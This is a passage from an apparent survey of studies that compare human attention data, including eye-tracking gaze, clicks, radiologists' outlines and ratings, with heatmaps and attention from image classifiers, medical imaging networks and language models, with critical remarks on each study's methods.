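The free viewing always came first, so familiarity with the pictures may explain part of the change. Still, gaze from free viewing is a doubtful standard for judging a classifier's heatmap. Yang and colleagues also cite Hwu and others (2021), who found that heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation resembled the gaze of people attending to a task more than that of inattentive people.

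### The pull of the centre

Das and colleagues compared their deblurring maps with the attention of two networks that answered questions about pictures. The Stacked Attention Network produces one map per question, and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network produces three, based on single words, phrases and the whole question. The researchers reduced every map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the cells and correlated the ranks. They also tested a model by Judd and others that takes the picture but not the question as input and predicts where people look when they view the picture freely for three seconds.

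| Compared with the human maps | All human maps | Only maps not centred |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Gaze predictor by Judd and others | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Central blob | 0.458 | – |
| Other people | 0.623 | – |
| Random map | 0.000 | – |

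The gaze predictor matched the human maps almost twice as well as any of the networks, although it had no access to the question. Its advantage comes mostly from favouring the centre of the picture. Its maps correlate at 0.877 with a central blob, and the blob alone correlates at 0.458 with the human maps. Das and colleagues suggest that question writers tended to ask about prominent objects, which photographers tend to place in the centre.

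To remove this effect, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the blob. The gaze predictor's correlation then fell below zero, and the networks scored higher. The correction is harsh, because a central map can't score above zero on the maps that remain. Still, it shows that the networks' attention contains some information about the question that a general gaze predictor lacks. How much is hard to judge, because Das and colleagues don't report how well people agree with each other on the reduced set. A correlation of 0.114 would mean more if agreement between people were only 0.3 on that set than if it were still 0.6.

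All these correlations are also somewhat too low. Workers left large parts of each picture untouched, so many cells in the human maps had the same value, and the researchers broke the ties with tiny random numbers. The order of those cells is therefore random and can match the order in a model's attention only by chance.

Das and colleagues noted that the more accurate network's maps agreed slightly better with people's. That network answered 62.1 per cent of the questions correctly, and the other answered 58.9 per cent. This is weak evidence for a trend, because they compared only two networks and one of the more accurate network's three maps scored lower than the other network's map.

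A central baseline is just as hard to beat when the human data are clicks. Fel and colleagues averaged all ClickMe maps into one map and used it as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of their 84 image classifiers produced heatmaps that matched the players' clicks better than this average map did.

### What people like in a heatmap

Asking people to rate heatmaps avoids the need for a reference map, but Mohseni and colleagues found that the ratings have their own biases. They showed 200 online workers Grad-CAM heatmaps for pictures of cats and dogs and asked them to rate how well the AI was explaining the object, on a scale from 1 to 10. Nobody rated any heatmap below 3, although several heatmaps scored below 0.3 out of 1 against both the object outlines and the combined loops. Those heatmaps covered only one animal in pictures that showed more than one. The raters may not have checked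 whether anything was missing.

Another group rated LIME heatmaps for the same pictures and classifier. LIME scores patches of neighbouring pixels together, so its heatmaps look blocky, while Grad-CAM's look smooth. People rated the LIME heatmaps lower, and the relation between ratings and measured error differed between the methods. Mohseni and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards a certain visual appearance. But the two methods also highlight different places, so isolating the effect of blockiness would require showing the same heatmap in a smooth and a blocky version.

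The raters also penalised heatmaps more for missing parts of the animal than for highlighting background. In a regression of error on rating, the slope was −0.31 for missed parts and −0.12 for background, so heatmaps with high ratings had only slightly less background error than those with low ratings. People who use ratings to catch models that rely on the wrong evidence may therefore miss a classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them, because its heatmap would highlight background.

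### Imitating the gaze of people who explain

Yang and colleagues wanted a gaze-based reference that would work for any number of pictures. They recorded 42 more people in the explanation task, bringing the total to 62. For each person and picture, they fitted a statistical model of which regions the person looked at and how likely their gaze was to move from one to another. Grouping people by these patterns gave an explorative group, who looked at many features, and a focused group, who looked at only a few.

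Two data scientists rated the typed explanations. People with more explorative gaze wrote better ones, with a correlation of 0.48 after controlling for their command of English. The benchmark therefore uses only the gaze of the explorative group, 47 of the 62 people. This makes the reference stricter but also more debatable, because people who intend to write a full explanation will look for things to mention, including features they did not need in order to recognise the object.

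The researchers then trained a model, the human saliency imitator, to predict such gaze maps from a picture and its label. It builds on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The 160 pictures were too few to train it from scratch, so they first trained it on SALICON, a set of 10,000 training pictures that people viewed without a task. People made the SALICON maps by moving a mouse over a blurred picture to wherever they wanted to look, according to Das and colleagues. To get a map for each object, Yang and colleagues kept only the points inside that object's outline.

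On pictures left out of training, the imitator's maps correlated at 0.88 with the human ones. Without the final training on the explanation task, the correlation was 0.73, so that task evidently produces different maps from free viewing. A simpler version that never saw the label still reached 0.875, so the label added almost nothing, probably because each picture had only one main kind of object to look at. The imitator has not been tested on whether it could shift its prediction from the dog to the sofa in the same photograph.

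Yang and colleagues used the imitator to rank three explanation methods for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet pictures. RISE came first, with a mean absolute error of 0.44. RISE covers random parts of a picture many times and adds up the masks, weighted by the network's score for the class. Grad-CAM was second at 0.70, and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly highlights edges, was last at 0.89.

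This ranking may be unreliable because the imitator was trained on the explanation task with 20 kinds of object but predicted gaze for 1,000, with no human recordings to check the predictions against. The errors are also surprisingly large. If all maps ran from 0 to 1, an error of 0.89 would mean almost complete disagreement at nearly every pixel, but edge maps and gaze maps are both dark across much of an image and should match there. The scaling of the maps may have affected the ranking as much as their resemblance to gaze did. The researchers left other measures to future work.

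### Looking longer without finding it important

Gaze maps usually give more weight to places where people looked longer or more often. Wang and Alexa (2017), in *Maps of Visual Importance*, argue that this confuses looking with importance. People look longer at cluttered or half-hidden objects because these are hard to make out, and at objects that don't belong in the scene. Viewers also follow the gaze of people in the picture. They can look straight at something without noticing it. In a well-known experiment, many viewers of a film missed a person in a gorilla costume, and Memmert (2006) found with an eye tracker that noticing the gorilla did not depend on looking at it.

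Wang and Alexa used memory to test their argument. When people recall a picture in front of an empty screen, their eyes tend to return to where the remembered objects were. Thirty people looked at 100 photographs for five seconds each and then spent five seconds recalling each one in front of a grey screen. Wang and Alexa counted a fixation during viewing as important only if a fixation during recall matched it.

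Recalled positions are shifted and distorted, so Wang and Alexa had to align them with the viewing fixations before matching the two. For each recall fixation, they averaged the viewing fixations, giving nearby ones the most weight. They then bent the whole recall pattern towards these averages while keeping its overall shape. In their strictest version, they kept a viewing fixation only if a recall fixation now lay within one degree of visual angle of it.

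With strict matching, the most-viewed place changed in about 40 per cent of the pictures. Mirrors lost importance. They attract gaze because they reflect many interesting things, but once viewers recognise a mirror, they can look at the things themselves. Horizons, illegible text, an exit sign and a white box against a black background also lost importance. The box probably drew gaze by contrast alone. People in the scene kept their importance in some pictures and lost it in others, depending on their role in the composition.

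The recall method also has weaknesses. Recalling 100 pictures was tiring, and some participants stopped moving their eyes. Wang and Alexa analysed only the 14 people whose gaze during recall most resembled their gaze during viewing, which may make recall look more orderly than it usually is. People also don't always remember what they would need to classify an image. They can forget an exit sign even when it is the best evidence that a photograph shows a public building. Recall is therefore not a better standard for a classifier's heatmap, but the mirrors and horizons do show that the brightest spot in a gaze map may be a place that people examined and dismissed.

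### Can anyone classify the picture from the marked region?

If a human map shows the evidence for a label, the label should be recoverable from the marked region alone. Müller and colleagues tested this by showing people and a network only 5 per cent of each picture. They used 60 photographs: 20 with a defining object (lighthouses and windmills), 20 indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They cut four fragments from each photograph and blacked out the rest.

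The gaze and drawing fragments came from the 25 people in the earlier lighthouse study, who had deliberately looked at the relevant areas and outlined them. The other two types came from Grad-CAM and XRAI explanations of the decisions of a ResNet-152 convolutional network. XRAI divides a picture into areas with clear edges and scores each area by its integrated gradients.

New participants read a word such as "desert" and then decided whether the fragment matched it. In one experiment, wrong words could be any of the other five classes, so people could often rule them out by colour or texture alone. In a harder version with 24 other people, the wrong word was always the similar class, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The table shows the errors from the harder version, and its last column shows how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for the same fragments.

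| Photographs | Region chosen by | People's errors | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 4.0% | 7 of 20 |
| Objects | Drawing | 4.2% | 16 of 20 |
| Objects | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6 of 20 |
| Objects | XRAI | 7.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 6.2% | 0 of 20 |
| Indoor scenes | Drawing | 9.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Indoor scenes | Grad-CAM | 6.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Indoor scenes | XRAI | 16.2% | 0 of 20 |
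| Landscapes | Gaze | 12.9% | 1 of 20 |
| Landscapes | Drawing | 10.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Landscapes | Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 3 of 20 |
| Landscapes | XRAI | 19.4% | 0 of 20 |

Neither explanation method was better for people in general. As in the earlier study, Grad-CAM often left out the distinctive top of a lighthouse or windmill. XRAI did well with these objects but badly indoors, where it chose things with clear edges that could belong to many rooms, such as chair seats or dark computer screens. Grad-CAM, by contrast, chose the dishes on a dining table. When 32 of the participants rated all the fragments afterwards, their ratings followed the same pattern.

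Both people and the network did better with XRAI for objects and with Grad-CAM for landscapes. The evidence for the network is slight. It recognised ten object pictures with XRAI and six with Grad-CAM, three landscapes with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI, and no indoor scene from any fragment. It also had the harder task, because it had to choose among 365 classes, while people only had to accept or reject one word.

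People and the network differ much more clearly over the human maps. For lighthouses and windmills, people had an error rate of about 4 per cent with both gaze and drawing fragments, though they responded slightly faster to the drawings. The network recognised 16 of the 20 drawing fragments but only seven of the gaze fragments. Both kinds of fragment showed largely the same content, so a likely reason for the network's uneven results is their shape. A drawing usually gives one connected area, whereas gaze gives several round patches with sharp edges on a black background. People can ignore the edges, but the network had been trained on whole photographs. Müller and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by showing the fragments with soft edges, or by giving an attribution map the patchy look of gaze.

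Fragment size also affects the results. With fragments covering 5 per cent of the picture, XRAI was the worst method for people on indoor scenes. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the fragments to more than 30 per cent, XRAI became the best method for indoor scenes, and the correct class was among the network's five best guesses about 90 per cent of the time. They could not enlarge the gaze-based fragments in the same way for lighthouses and windmills, because in 15 of those 20 pictures nobody had looked at as much as a tenth of the image.

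These results make it hard to treat any single human map as the reference, because a heatmap's score depends on which human map the researcher uses. They also make it more plausible that a low score comes from a flaw in the attribution method, since the network did better with the regions people drew than with the regions Grad-CAM had extracted from that same network. Müller and colleagues cite a similar finding by Liu and others (2023), in which gaze maps identified the regions important to a network better than four explanation methods did.

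The regions people mark as important are not always the ones that best help other people recognise an image. In a 2019 experiment that Müller and colleagues review, Zhang and others (not the group behind the pointing game) had people rank 50 pieces of a photograph by importance. The participants put the pieces of the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other people, shown the pieces one by one, needed fewer to recognise the scene when the order came from an explanation method, because it included some of the surroundings early. Gaze can do better than heatmaps when a task depends on one small detail. Rong and others (2021) recorded where people looked while telling apart two very similar species of bird. A network needed a smaller area of the image to classify the birds well with these gaze maps than with heatmaps.

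### Do more accurate models agree less with people?

Results from the two networks in the deblurring study suggested that agreement rises with accuracy. Fel and colleagues tested this with 84 networks and the ImageNet pictures from the clicking games. For each network, they calculated a plain gradient map and its rank correlation with the clicks on the same picture. They then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the players, so a score of 100 per cent means that the network's maps match the clicks as well as the two halves match each other.

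DenseNet121, an older convolutional network, matched the clicks best, at 38 per cent, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84, classified 85.8 per cent of the pictures correctly but matched the clicks at only 22 per cent. BagNet33, which classifies a picture from small patches and gets only 63 per cent right, matched the clicks equally well. Agreement with the Clicktionary maps, where both players were human, declined in the same way.

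Fel and colleagues also tested how much evidence people need, because two observers can value the same region and still use it differently. They showed 199 people pictures with 1 to 100 per cent of the most-clicked pixels visible against a background of noise. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether there was an animal. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. BagNet33 resembled people most, and more accurate networks resembled them less. As with the black masks in Dresden, part of this difference may come from how poorly a network classifies images with an unnatural background.

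The reliance on plain gradients, which Fel and colleagues chose because they work for every network without special settings, is a larger concern. Bang and colleagues found that the choice of attribution method strongly affects the overlap with human regions. If gradients describe newer networks less well than older ones, the measured agreement would fall even if both relied on the same regions. Repeating the comparison with several attribution methods would show how much of the decline remains.

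Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The newest networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may exploit regularities in ImageNet that have little to do with the objects. They consider the second at least as likely, because many ImageNet labels are wrong and beating people on such labels isn't clearly an achievement. The decline isn't inevitable, since training a vision transformer (an image model built on the transformer design) on the clicks raised both its accuracy and its agreement with people. The results apply only to naming objects in ImageNet, and networks trained for other tasks may behave differently.

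*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the ClickMe result with the same clicks, so it doesn't count as a replication. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extend the argument to more kinds of evidence. They report that agreement with the perception and brain responses of primates, including humans, once rose as networks improved. Across three benchmarks, it has since levelled off, and in some cases worsened, as networks approach or exceed human accuracy. This pattern could reconcile the small improvement in 2016 with the fall that Fel and colleagues measured. Linsley and Serre also worked on the 2022 study, so confirmation from an independent group would carry more weight.

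## Radiologists' markings and gaze compared with heatmaps

Medical images avoid some of the problems of everyday photographs. Trained specialists mark them, and a tumour's location does not depend on what catches a viewer's eye. A biopsy can often confirm that the tumour is cancer. Radiologists also examine images and dictate their findings as part of their job, so researchers can record their gaze during something close to ordinary work. But specialists can disagree about where a finding is, how far it extends and what it shows.

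### Outlines of findings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely radiologists agreed on where findings were, and used that agreement as a ceiling for the heatmaps. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, including enlarged hearts, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and pointed to the most representative spot in each. Seven attribution methods produced heatmaps for networks trained to identify which findings an X-ray showed, but not where they were.

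The researchers scored the second group's outlines and the heatmaps against the first group's outlines. They told the radiologists which findings were present and scored heatmaps only where the network had detected the finding, so the comparison covers only how well each located the findings.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 26.6 per cent lower than the radiologists', and its score in the pointing game was 29.4 per cent lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. Heatmaps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, with each cell covering a square about 143 pixels wide on a typical X-ray.

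For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1 per cent higher than the radiologists'. Consolidation often has vague edges, so a broad, smooth patch may overlap with one person's outline better than another person's careful outline does. The higher overlap is therefore weak evidence that the network locates consolidation more accurately than radiologists do.

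The radiologists' highest average IoU was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts. In the pointing game, they scored above 0.9 for four of the ten findings. They evidently agree more on a finding's location than on its boundaries, so low overlap alone is weak evidence against a heatmap.

*Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* (Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues, 2023) found little overlap between heatmaps and tumours on mammograms. The mammograms came from 191 women with biopsy-proven cancer in a Finnish screening programme. Two radiologists together outlined the tumours in 370 images. They could not outline the tumour in another 12 because it was visible only in the other view of the same breast.

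Pertuz and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to four published detection systems and set the cut-off for each heatmap to the value that gave the greatest overlap with the tumour. Even so, the median Dice coefficient, which is F1 calculated over pixels, ranged from only 0.04 to 0.38. End2End had the lowest overlap, although it detected cancer best, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.69 compared with 0.53 to 0.57 for the other three.

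Pertuz and colleagues conclude that successful systems use information from large areas of the breast, not just the tumour. This is plausible, since patterns across the whole breast also help to predict future cancer. But the evidence comes from four systems, three of which did little better than guessing on these images. End2End itself did much worse than in its developers' test, where its ROC-AUC was 0.95. Its heatmaps may also be uninformative. Their median Dice coefficient was 0.04, the same as highlighting the entire image would give if a tumour filled 2 per cent of it.

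Two of the weaker systems were designed to focus on small regions to make them easier to interpret. Pertuz and colleagues therefore ask whether making a system more interpretable makes it worse at detection. On chest X-rays, an interpretable system need not be worse. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that explains its decisions through separate patches of the image. Its average ROC-AUC on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues used was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network.

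### Heatmaps in front of readers

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement on computed tomography (CT), which shows the body in cross-sections. Across 912 lung images, Grad-CAM heatmaps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and scored 0.91 in the pointing game. The three radiologists also agreed closely with one another about lesions, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.91.

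An IoU of 0.72 is unusually high. It equals the radiologists' best figure in the chest X-ray study, which they reached on the heart, a much larger target than most lung tumours. The 912 images come from only 24 patients, 38 each, so many show nearly the same anatomy. Half of the images are from patients without cancer, and a healthy lung has no lesion to outline, so it is unclear how these images were counted in the average.

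Nady and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps helped the radiologists, who each assessed the images first without heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Because the heatmaps always came second, practice and memory could explain some or all of this improvement, since people are usually faster when they see an image again and may notice an earlier mistake. A fairer test would have half the radiologists start with the heatmaps, or include a group that read the images twice without any.

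The rise in accuracy corresponds to about 29 images per radiologist, fewer than the 38 from a single patient. A radiologist who changed their mind about one patient could therefore produce the whole gain. The heatmaps may also have revealed the model's answer, which was correct for more than 99 per cent of the test images. Researchers would have to compare the heatmaps with the model's prediction alone to find out whether the explanation itself helps.

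Few studies measure how explanations affect image readers or their workflow. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found none that did. In one benchmark it describes, Grad-CAM scored only 0.41 in the pointing game.

Radiologists may also disagree about what a highlighted area shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists single images from 20 lung CT scans, along with heatmaps for a system that detects cancer. The researchers made the heatmaps by hiding one small block of the scan at a time and recording how much the system's cancer score changed. The system had misclassified three benign cases and two malignant ones. The radiologists drew boxes around the areas they considered important and described them in the terms they would use in a report.

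The radiologists described 41 distinct areas. Everyone who described a given area agreed on its main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only five of them. Unanimity is a strict standard, though, because each area had about 25 descriptions. Even if each radiologist independently had a 95 per cent chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would agree only 28 per cent of the time. Average agreement on benign cases was 72 per cent when the system classified them correctly and 66 per cent when it misclassified them. For malignant cases, the figures were 70 and 50 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

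Agreement was almost perfect for several blood vessels and for an area of the diaphragm and ribs. So radiologists could recognise a highlighted structure without learning why it affected the system's output. The study cannot show whether they would have chosen the same areas themselves, because the heatmap and a zoomed view had already directed their attention there.

Most radiologists also saw a nodule in the benign cases that the system had called malignant. They used suspicious terms such as "lobulated" more often for these cases than for the other benign ones, so the heatmaps gave them little reason to reject the system's mistake. Their descriptions of the two cancers the system missed did not differ significantly from those of the other cancers. Gandomkar and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists might overrule the system. Two cases are too few to establish that, and the radiologists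 knew the system's decisions, which may have influenced their wording.

### Gaze during diagnosis

Gaze recordings can show where radiologists look before they see any heatmap. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read while dictating reports. They compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average map of the other four, and scored Grad-CAM heatmaps against the same kind of average. They also tested a baseline that highlights the lungs and the space between them on every X-ray.

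Chest X-rays all show the same organs in roughly the same places, so centre bias is even stronger than in photographs. To correct for this bias, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues averaged the gaze over all the X-rays and fitted this average map to each patient's lungs and heart. They then took each heatmap's correlation with the radiologists' gaze and subtracted its correlation with the average map. The last column of the table gives the shuffled AUC, which is 0.5 for random maps.

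| Compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Corrected correlation | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Lung region | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.529 |

Before the correction, the lung region matched a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did. After the correction, the lung region's score fell far below zero, while Grad-CAM scored as well as the radiologists when the network had attention gates, which are learned masks that emphasise parts of the image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as much as another radiologist's gaze does.

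The corrected correlations support this only in a narrow sense, since both are close to zero. A radiologist's gaze correlates at 0.632 with the other radiologists' gaze on the same X-ray and at about 0.604 with the average gaze over all X-rays. For Grad-CAM, the figures are 0.343 and about 0.314. Both differences are about 0.03, although Grad-CAM matches the gaze much less well overall. The correction may also be too strong, because an average over many X-rays contains less random variation than an average of four people on one X-ray. On shuffled AUC, radiologists still match one another better than Grad-CAM matches them.

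A shared routine could explain much of the agreement in where radiologists look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compared the gaze paths of five radiologists on 41 chest X-rays and found average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, which it attributes to routines from clinical training. Radiologists who check the lungs in the same order would produce similar paths even if the X-rays showed different diseases.

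*Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 41 studies that combine gaze with neural networks. In one of them, Kim and others compared six kinds of heatmap with gaze on chest X-rays and found closer agreement when the network's prediction was correct. Saporta and colleagues similarly found that heatmaps overlapped more with radiologists' outlines when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. That calculation included wrong predictions, which have no overlap by definition, so part of the correlation may reflect accuracy.

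Duan and colleagues suggest that a model's decision is reliable if its heatmap closely matches a doctor's gaze. The findings of Kim and others do not justify such a strong conclusion, because a network can focus on the right part of the lung and still misjudge what is there. Agreement is also weaker evidence of reliability if the network learned from gaze, as in *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), where the heatmaps compared are the model's predictions of gaze.

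### Looking for what is not there

Radiologists have to search for a disease before they can report it, so they also look at areas where they find nothing. For example, a radiologist viewing an image of a patient with an enlarged heart may check the top of each lung for trapped air and find none. The gaze map is then bright at the top of the lungs, while an accurate heatmap for the enlarged heart is dark there.

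Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared radiologists' gaze with Grad-CAM heatmaps from the ordinary network. The correlation was 0.437 when they averaged the heatmaps for all 14 labels, but 0.252 when they included only the labels that the network predicted to be present. They suggest that the full set matched better because radiologists look for every abnormality, including those a patient does not have.

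Radiologists' visual search is especially hard to interpret on normal X-rays. The corrected correlation between radiologists was −0.056 on the 17 normal X-rays, compared with 0.048 on the 74 abnormal ones. The corresponding figures for Grad-CAM were −0.047 and 0.045. Without an abnormality to attract their attention, radiologists viewing the same X-ray had little in common in where they looked beyond their usual routine.

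An experienced radiologist may recognise an enlarged heart at a glance and spend the remaining time on a faint shadow that turns out to be harmless. A map based on viewing time then gives most weight to the shadow, although the heart determined the diagnosis. *Bridging human and machine intelligence* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that experts also spend less time than novices on areas that do not help the diagnosis. Experts' gaze may therefore include less irrelevant looking, but a short look does not show that an area was unimportant.

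Most gaze recordings for X-rays also combine several findings in one gaze map, while Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each finding. Suppose a radiologist divides the viewing time equally among three findings in different places. A heatmap that perfectly matches the gaze on one finding would account for only a third of the viewing time in the full gaze map.

Awasthi and colleagues use the dictated report to try to separate the findings. Their system takes a video of the gaze and a summary of the report, predicts when the radiologist was attending to each finding, and averages the gaze over that period to produce one map per finding. This works only if the radiologist looks at each finding while describing it. A radiologist can describe the heart while already looking at the lungs, and may look at one place both to confirm one disease and to rule out another.

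### Possible causes of a mismatch

As with photographs, a poor match can come from the network, the heatmap method or the radiologists. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which a network uses the right evidence, but people reject the network because the heatmap method fails to show that evidence.

Human data can sometimes rule out disagreement between radiologists as the reason a heatmap scores poorly. For support devices, the radiologists scored above 0.9 in the pointing game, while Grad-CAM scored only 0.357. The network itself was highly accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 0.969. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a likely cause of the gap, since tubes are long and thin, but the network might also use other signs that a patient is seriously ill.

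When a heatmap doesn't match a radiologist's gaze, the cause may also be the radiologist's behaviour. Comparing the heatmap with an outline of the finding helps identify the cause. If the heatmap matches the outline but not the gaze, the radiologist was probably searching elsewhere or recognised the finding quickly. If it matches neither, the cause is more likely to be the network or the heatmap method.

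Telling those two apart requires testing the network itself. For End2End, researchers could replace the tumour in a mammogram with realistic healthy tissue and run the system again. If the cancer score hardly changed, the system would have been relying on something other than the tumour, as Pertuz and colleagues suspect. A large drop would suggest that the tumour mattered and Grad-CAM had failed to show it.

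## Eye movements during reading and programming compared with language models

Gaze comparisons are in one respect easier with text than with X-rays, because people read the same words that a language model processes. Researchers can give each word one score from people and one from the model. But people have to look at most of the words in a sentence to read it, and they may look longer at a word because it answers their question, or because it is long, rare or confusing.

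### From fixations to word scores

An eye tracker samples the position of a person's gaze many times a second. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich et al., 2026) describes how researchers turn these samples into scores. Software first groups successive samples into fixations. One widely used algorithm counts samples as a single fixation if they lie within a window of a set size. Others use speed, since the eye moves much faster between fixations than during them. The start and end of a fixation can vary greatly with the algorithm and its settings. If the window is too large, fixations on two short neighbouring words may merge, and the time spent on both is then assigned to one.

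The software next draws a box around each word on the screen and assigns every fixation to the box it falls in. *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior* (Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reader who looked twice at the word "Mary" in a sentence that introduces a woman called Mary French. The reader fixated on the word for 233 milliseconds, looked at another word, then came back for 198 milliseconds. The first-pass time, which ends when the eyes first leave the word, is therefore 233 milliseconds, and the total reading time is 431 milliseconds.

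Researchers then divide each word's total by the reader's time on the whole text and average the resulting shares over readers. If this reader spent 4,310 milliseconds on the sentence, "Mary" took up 10 per cent of that time. Researchers use the averaged shares as the human scores to compare with an attribution.

Most comparisons use total reading time, which combines time spent reading forward with time spent going back. For "Mary", the first 233 milliseconds were spent reading forward and the other 198 going back. A word can therefore get a high score because readers needed time to recognise it, or because they went back to it after reading something later in the sentence.

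### Accurate models with less human-like attention

*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to compare readers' gaze with the attention of question-answering models. The best-performing model was not the one whose attention most resembled human gaze. The study used multiple-choice questions about film plots, and 23 native English speakers read 32 plot summaries of 200 to 250 words. The researchers compared their gaze with the attention weights of three kinds of model: convolutional networks; LSTMs, which process a text word by word and keep a memory of what came before; and XLNet, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on the questions.

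The nine best XLNet models together answered 91.0 per cent of the validation questions correctly, compared with 84.4 per cent for the LSTMs and 82.6 per cent for the convolutional networks. But the LSTMs' attention was significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet's, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence 0.003 lower on average. The convolutional networks were in between and did not differ significantly from either.

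The divergences were all around 0.02, far below the 0.22 for the invented film review, in which the model and the readers ranked the words almost identically. Sood and colleagues probably averaged over the words of a text instead of summing over them. If so, their values can be used to rank the three kinds of network, but not to tell how close any of them came to people.

How the researchers extracted attention may also explain XLNet's result. They took the weights from its last layer and kept the largest for each token. Abnar and Zuidema had found that a transformer's last-layer weights are a poor guide to which input words matter. The LSTMs and convolutional networks have a single stage of attention over the words, which makes their weights easier to trace to the input. XLNet might have relied on much the same words as people even if its last-layer weights did not reflect this.

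Sood and colleagues also tested whether models answer more accurately on texts where their attention is closer to human gaze. For each text, they counted how many of the nine models of each type answered correctly. The correlation between this count and the divergence of attention from gaze was −0.73 for the LSTMs and −0.72 for the convolutional networks, so more models tended to answer correctly when their attention was closer to gaze. For XLNet, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant.

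These correlations look stronger than they would in an ordinary sample because the researchers picked 16 texts on which most LSTMs and convolutional networks failed and 16 on which most succeeded, leaving out those in between. Different people also read the two sets, so part of the difference in divergence could come from the readers. XLNet answered nearly all of the questions correctly, so its accuracy varied little, and its weak correlation is not evidence that its success is unrelated to where its attention falls.

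### Gradients, raw attention and attention flow

In *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) found that readers' gaze on English sentences correlated strongly with gradient-based scores from language models, but not with attention-based ones. They concluded that gradients might be a more plausible way to interpret such models than attention weights.

Further work narrowed this conclusion to certain kinds of attention. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues) tested models on German, Dutch, English and Russian. Gradients again correlated strongly with gaze in all four languages, but so did first-layer attention and attention flow, which traces attention back through the layers to the input words.

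*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed figures. The researchers used laboratory recordings of 12 native English speakers, who read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge the sentiment and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to find a relation, such as the one between a person and an employer. They averaged the total time spent on each word across readers and compared it with scores from three pretrained transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They also trained two small networks from scratch on each task, one convolutional and one with a single layer of attention.

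Two simpler predictors served as baselines. One was the E-Z Reader, a model from psychology that simulates when the eyes move on and where they land, using a word's predictability and assumptions about the usual length of a jump. It has no information about the reader's task. The other was each word's rarity in a large collection of British English.

The table gives Spearman correlations with gaze. The researchers calculated each one over all words pooled together and also sentence by sentence.

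| Word scores from | Sentiment, pooled | Sentiment, per sentence | Relations, pooled | Relations, per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow from last layer | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| – after fine-tuning on the task | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| BERT, attention flow from first layer | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
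| RoBERTa, attention flow from last layer | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| T5, attention flow from last layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| BERT, raw attention in last layer | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, raw attention in last layer | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
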